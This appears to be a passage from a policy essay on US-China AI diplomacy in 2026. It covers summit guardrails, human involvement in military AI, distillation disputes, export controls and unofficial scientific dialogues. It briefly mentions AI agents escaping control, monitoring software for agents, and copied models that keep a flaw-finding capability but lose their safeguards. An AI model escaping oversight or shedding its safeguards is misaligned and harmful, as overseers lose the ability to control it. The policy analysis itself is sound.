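The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not discussed how to define it.

The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that the understanding covers only "major" decisions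 and that neither side had explained how it would work.

| Subject | Public record | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue (September) | Texts from both governments | Who attends and what they must discuss |
| Incident channel (September) | Texts from both governments | What counts as an incident and how fast to report it |
| Minimum guardrails (November) | Press reports and Trump's remarks | What the guardrails are |
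| Humans in military decisions (November) | Bessent's interview | Which decisions, and what being "involved" means |

The word "always" would make the military understanding much broader than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons. Some defence systems fire at incoming missiles automatically because a person would be too slow. Either the leaders did not mean to include these, or they count switching the system on as human involvement. An outsider would also find it very hard to check whether an officer had considered an AI system's advice before acting on it.

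Each government could show that it takes the understanding seriously by writing it into its own military rules. In June, Trump had ordered that the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons be updated within 90 days. If that directive included a requirement matching Bessent's account, and China adopted a similar regulation, that would be much better evidence than a television interview.

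Leaders and officials exchanged views at the 2026 meetings, but there is no public evidence yet that the two governments have exchanged a test method, a safeguard or an incident report through the new arrangements. They could provide public evidence without revealing anything sensitive, for example by announcing that both sides had answered a practice call on the incident channel.

### Each government's case

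Xi told Trump in September that China and the United States had more reasons to cooperate on AI than to compete. He said that each should use its strengths "rather than guarding against each other", and that they should work together to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control (Guangming Online, *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete*, 2026). A few days later, a Chinese spokesperson said that Beijing was willing to continue the dialogue (Beijing Review, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

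千龙网's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a commentary on a Beijing news site, proposes using the dialogue to share experience, assess risks jointly and agree on how to handle sudden dangers. It also argues that technological and trade barriers raise the cost of innovation for everyone. The commentary does not bind the government, but it suggests that Chinese officials would be willing to discuss these topics.

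Trump argues that international rules could hold AI back. In Shenzhen, he opposed global regulation while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump did accept a dialogue and an incident channel with China, so he evidently objects less to bilateral arrangements than to global rules. His administration also seeks to protect much of its AI technology from China.

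Each country's position serves its own interests. China has much less computing power, so it would gain more if the two stopped guarding against each other. The United States is ahead and has more to lose by sharing useful technology. Under the pact Stafford and Trager propose, the laggard would stay out of the race in exchange for the leader sharing its technology, but Xi has not offered that. Still, an argument that serves a country's interests can be correct. People in each country would benefit if the other's developers had better ways to stop an AI agent from escaping.

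### Distillation and the fear of being copied

Two weeks before Xi arrived in Washington, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. In distillation, a company sends a stronger model large numbers of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers, which it can do without stealing the original model.

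The technique is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use by competitors in their terms of service. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials in July talks had defended it as standard practice. An unnamed American official called it the main reason that Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several.

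This dispute makes joint testing harder, because a tester also has to prompt the model and keep the answers. A developer could reduce the risk of copying by allowing a fixed number of prompts and then blocking the account. The Network's language exercise used about 6,000 prompts, which is probably far too few to copy most of what a frontier model can do. But a limit would not help with questions about weapons, where a single good answer might be too sensitive to share.

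Distillation also gives the United States a reason to want Chinese developers to have good safeguards. A company might copy an American model's ability to find software flaws without copying its safeguards. Publishing a method for detecting misuse could make the copied model safer, but also easier to sell.

### Controls on chips, models and methods

In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne, the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but does not cover foreigners' use of them through a website or programming interface. It exempts technology that is already public through research papers or open-source releases. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology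 policy, reported that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

These rules could slow the exchange of unpublished tools. A Chinese laboratory might have to check whether its software for monitoring agents was on the list before sending it to a foreign institute. American researchers may already have to do something similar, checking their work against a government list of controlled items and their partners against sanctions lists. Publishing is easier because public material is exempt, so a laboratory that publishes a safety protocol does not have to decide whether a particular foreigner may read it.

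The United States tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, BigGo Finance reports. Analysts saw the new limits as one of several threats to the improvement in relations, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

Chip controls also complicate verification, the area that Bucknall and colleagues consider promising. An inspector who measured the computing power in a Chinese data centre would learn how well the American controls were working. If the owner had obtained restricted chips, the inspection would expose it to punishment for something unrelated to safety. China would therefore want a device that confirmed only whether a training run had stayed below an agreed size, without identifying the chips. Washington might reject such a limited check.

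### Rival groups of countries

Both governments are also gathering partners. At the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and Xi promoted it at that year's Asia-Pacific summit. At the July 2026 conference, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the organization, which will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. Chinese officials present it as a place for countries to cooperate on innovation. At the same conference, China's planning agency announced an action plan for AI cooperation in eight areas, including computing and security.

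Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025, aims to secure supplies of chips, AI technology and rare earths. Ten partners, including Germany, the Netherlands and the European Union, joined at its June 2026 summit, bringing the number of signatories to 24. The State Department later offered $1 million to $50 million for each of three projects to speed up and track shipments of chips, AI equipment and minerals, starting with a trial in Panama. The partners work together and pool political support, but their purpose is economic security, not AI safety.

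The Financial Times then reported a separate agreement in November, in which the United States and eight partners committed to protecting AI technology and supply networks from risks involving China. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) relays the report. A government in that group will now probably need a better justification for sharing technical knowledge with a Chinese institute.

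A country could in principle belong to both Pax Silica and the Chinese-led organisation, because the first deals with supplies and the second with wider cooperation. Safety could suffer if the two sides develop separate ways of testing models and get different scores for the same model, as three friendly institutes did in the Network's pilot. Each side could guard against this by testing an openly available model with both methods and publishing the results.

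### What scientists produce without their governments

Scientists and former officials from rival countries also meet in unofficial talks, which diplomats call track-II dialogues. Because they do not speak for their governments, they can explore an idea without committing anyone to it. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together Chinese and Western scientists, have published several joint statements. Participants at the Venice meeting named verification as a possible area for cooperation.

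Bucknall and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion, but their paper is not independent support for it because one co-author, Siddiqui, works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises these dialogues, and another, Yoshua Bengio, has taken part in them. The agreement shows that a group of specialists has a consistent view, but neither government necessarily shares it.

Another product is the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which Britain led. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, contributed to an interim version in May 2024. This semi-official project gave both countries a common description of the risks, and they did not have to agree on a response. At a discussion that Tanner and colleagues organised in July 2026, participants thought that different international forums were now focusing on similar risks, partly because of this report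 and the one from the UN's scientific panel. That is an impression from people who attend such forums, but officials who read the same reports could plausibly raise the same subjects.

The new official dialogue gives unofficial groups something more definite to influence. In October, specialists at a Brookings event in Washington discussed practical ways to run it, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Their advice could help with the points that the September texts left open. But if the governments later adopt sensible rules for reporting incidents, it may be hard to tell whose advice led to them, because many people will be able to claim they suggested them.

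Similar wording is weak evidence that a dialogue influenced officials. Scientists, Xi and dozens of governments have all called for human control of AI, so nobody can trace that phrase to one meeting. An unusual detail, such as a particular list of reportable incidents or a six-hour deadline for the first call, would be stronger evidence. An investigator could check whether a dialogue proposed it first, which officials received the proposal, and whether they remember using it.

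It would also help to compare proposals from unofficial dialogues with similar ones from ordinary policy papers. Suppose the two governments adopted 4 of 20 proposals from a dialogue. That would be weaker evidence of the dialogue's influence if they had also adopted 3 of 20 similar proposals from policy papers. The dialogue's organisers may also have chosen ideas that officials had already told them were acceptable. This is especially likely if participants need their government's permission to attend, because a joint statement may then reflect what the government already thinks.

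Organisers could make it easier to tell whether the dialogue changed policy by keeping a dated record of each proposal, including rejected ones, and of who later briefed which officials. They could release the record after several years, when it would embarrass fewer people. If the incident channel eventually used a definition that first appeared in the record, and officials on both sides confirmed that they got it from the dialogue, that would be strong evidence of the dialogue's influence.
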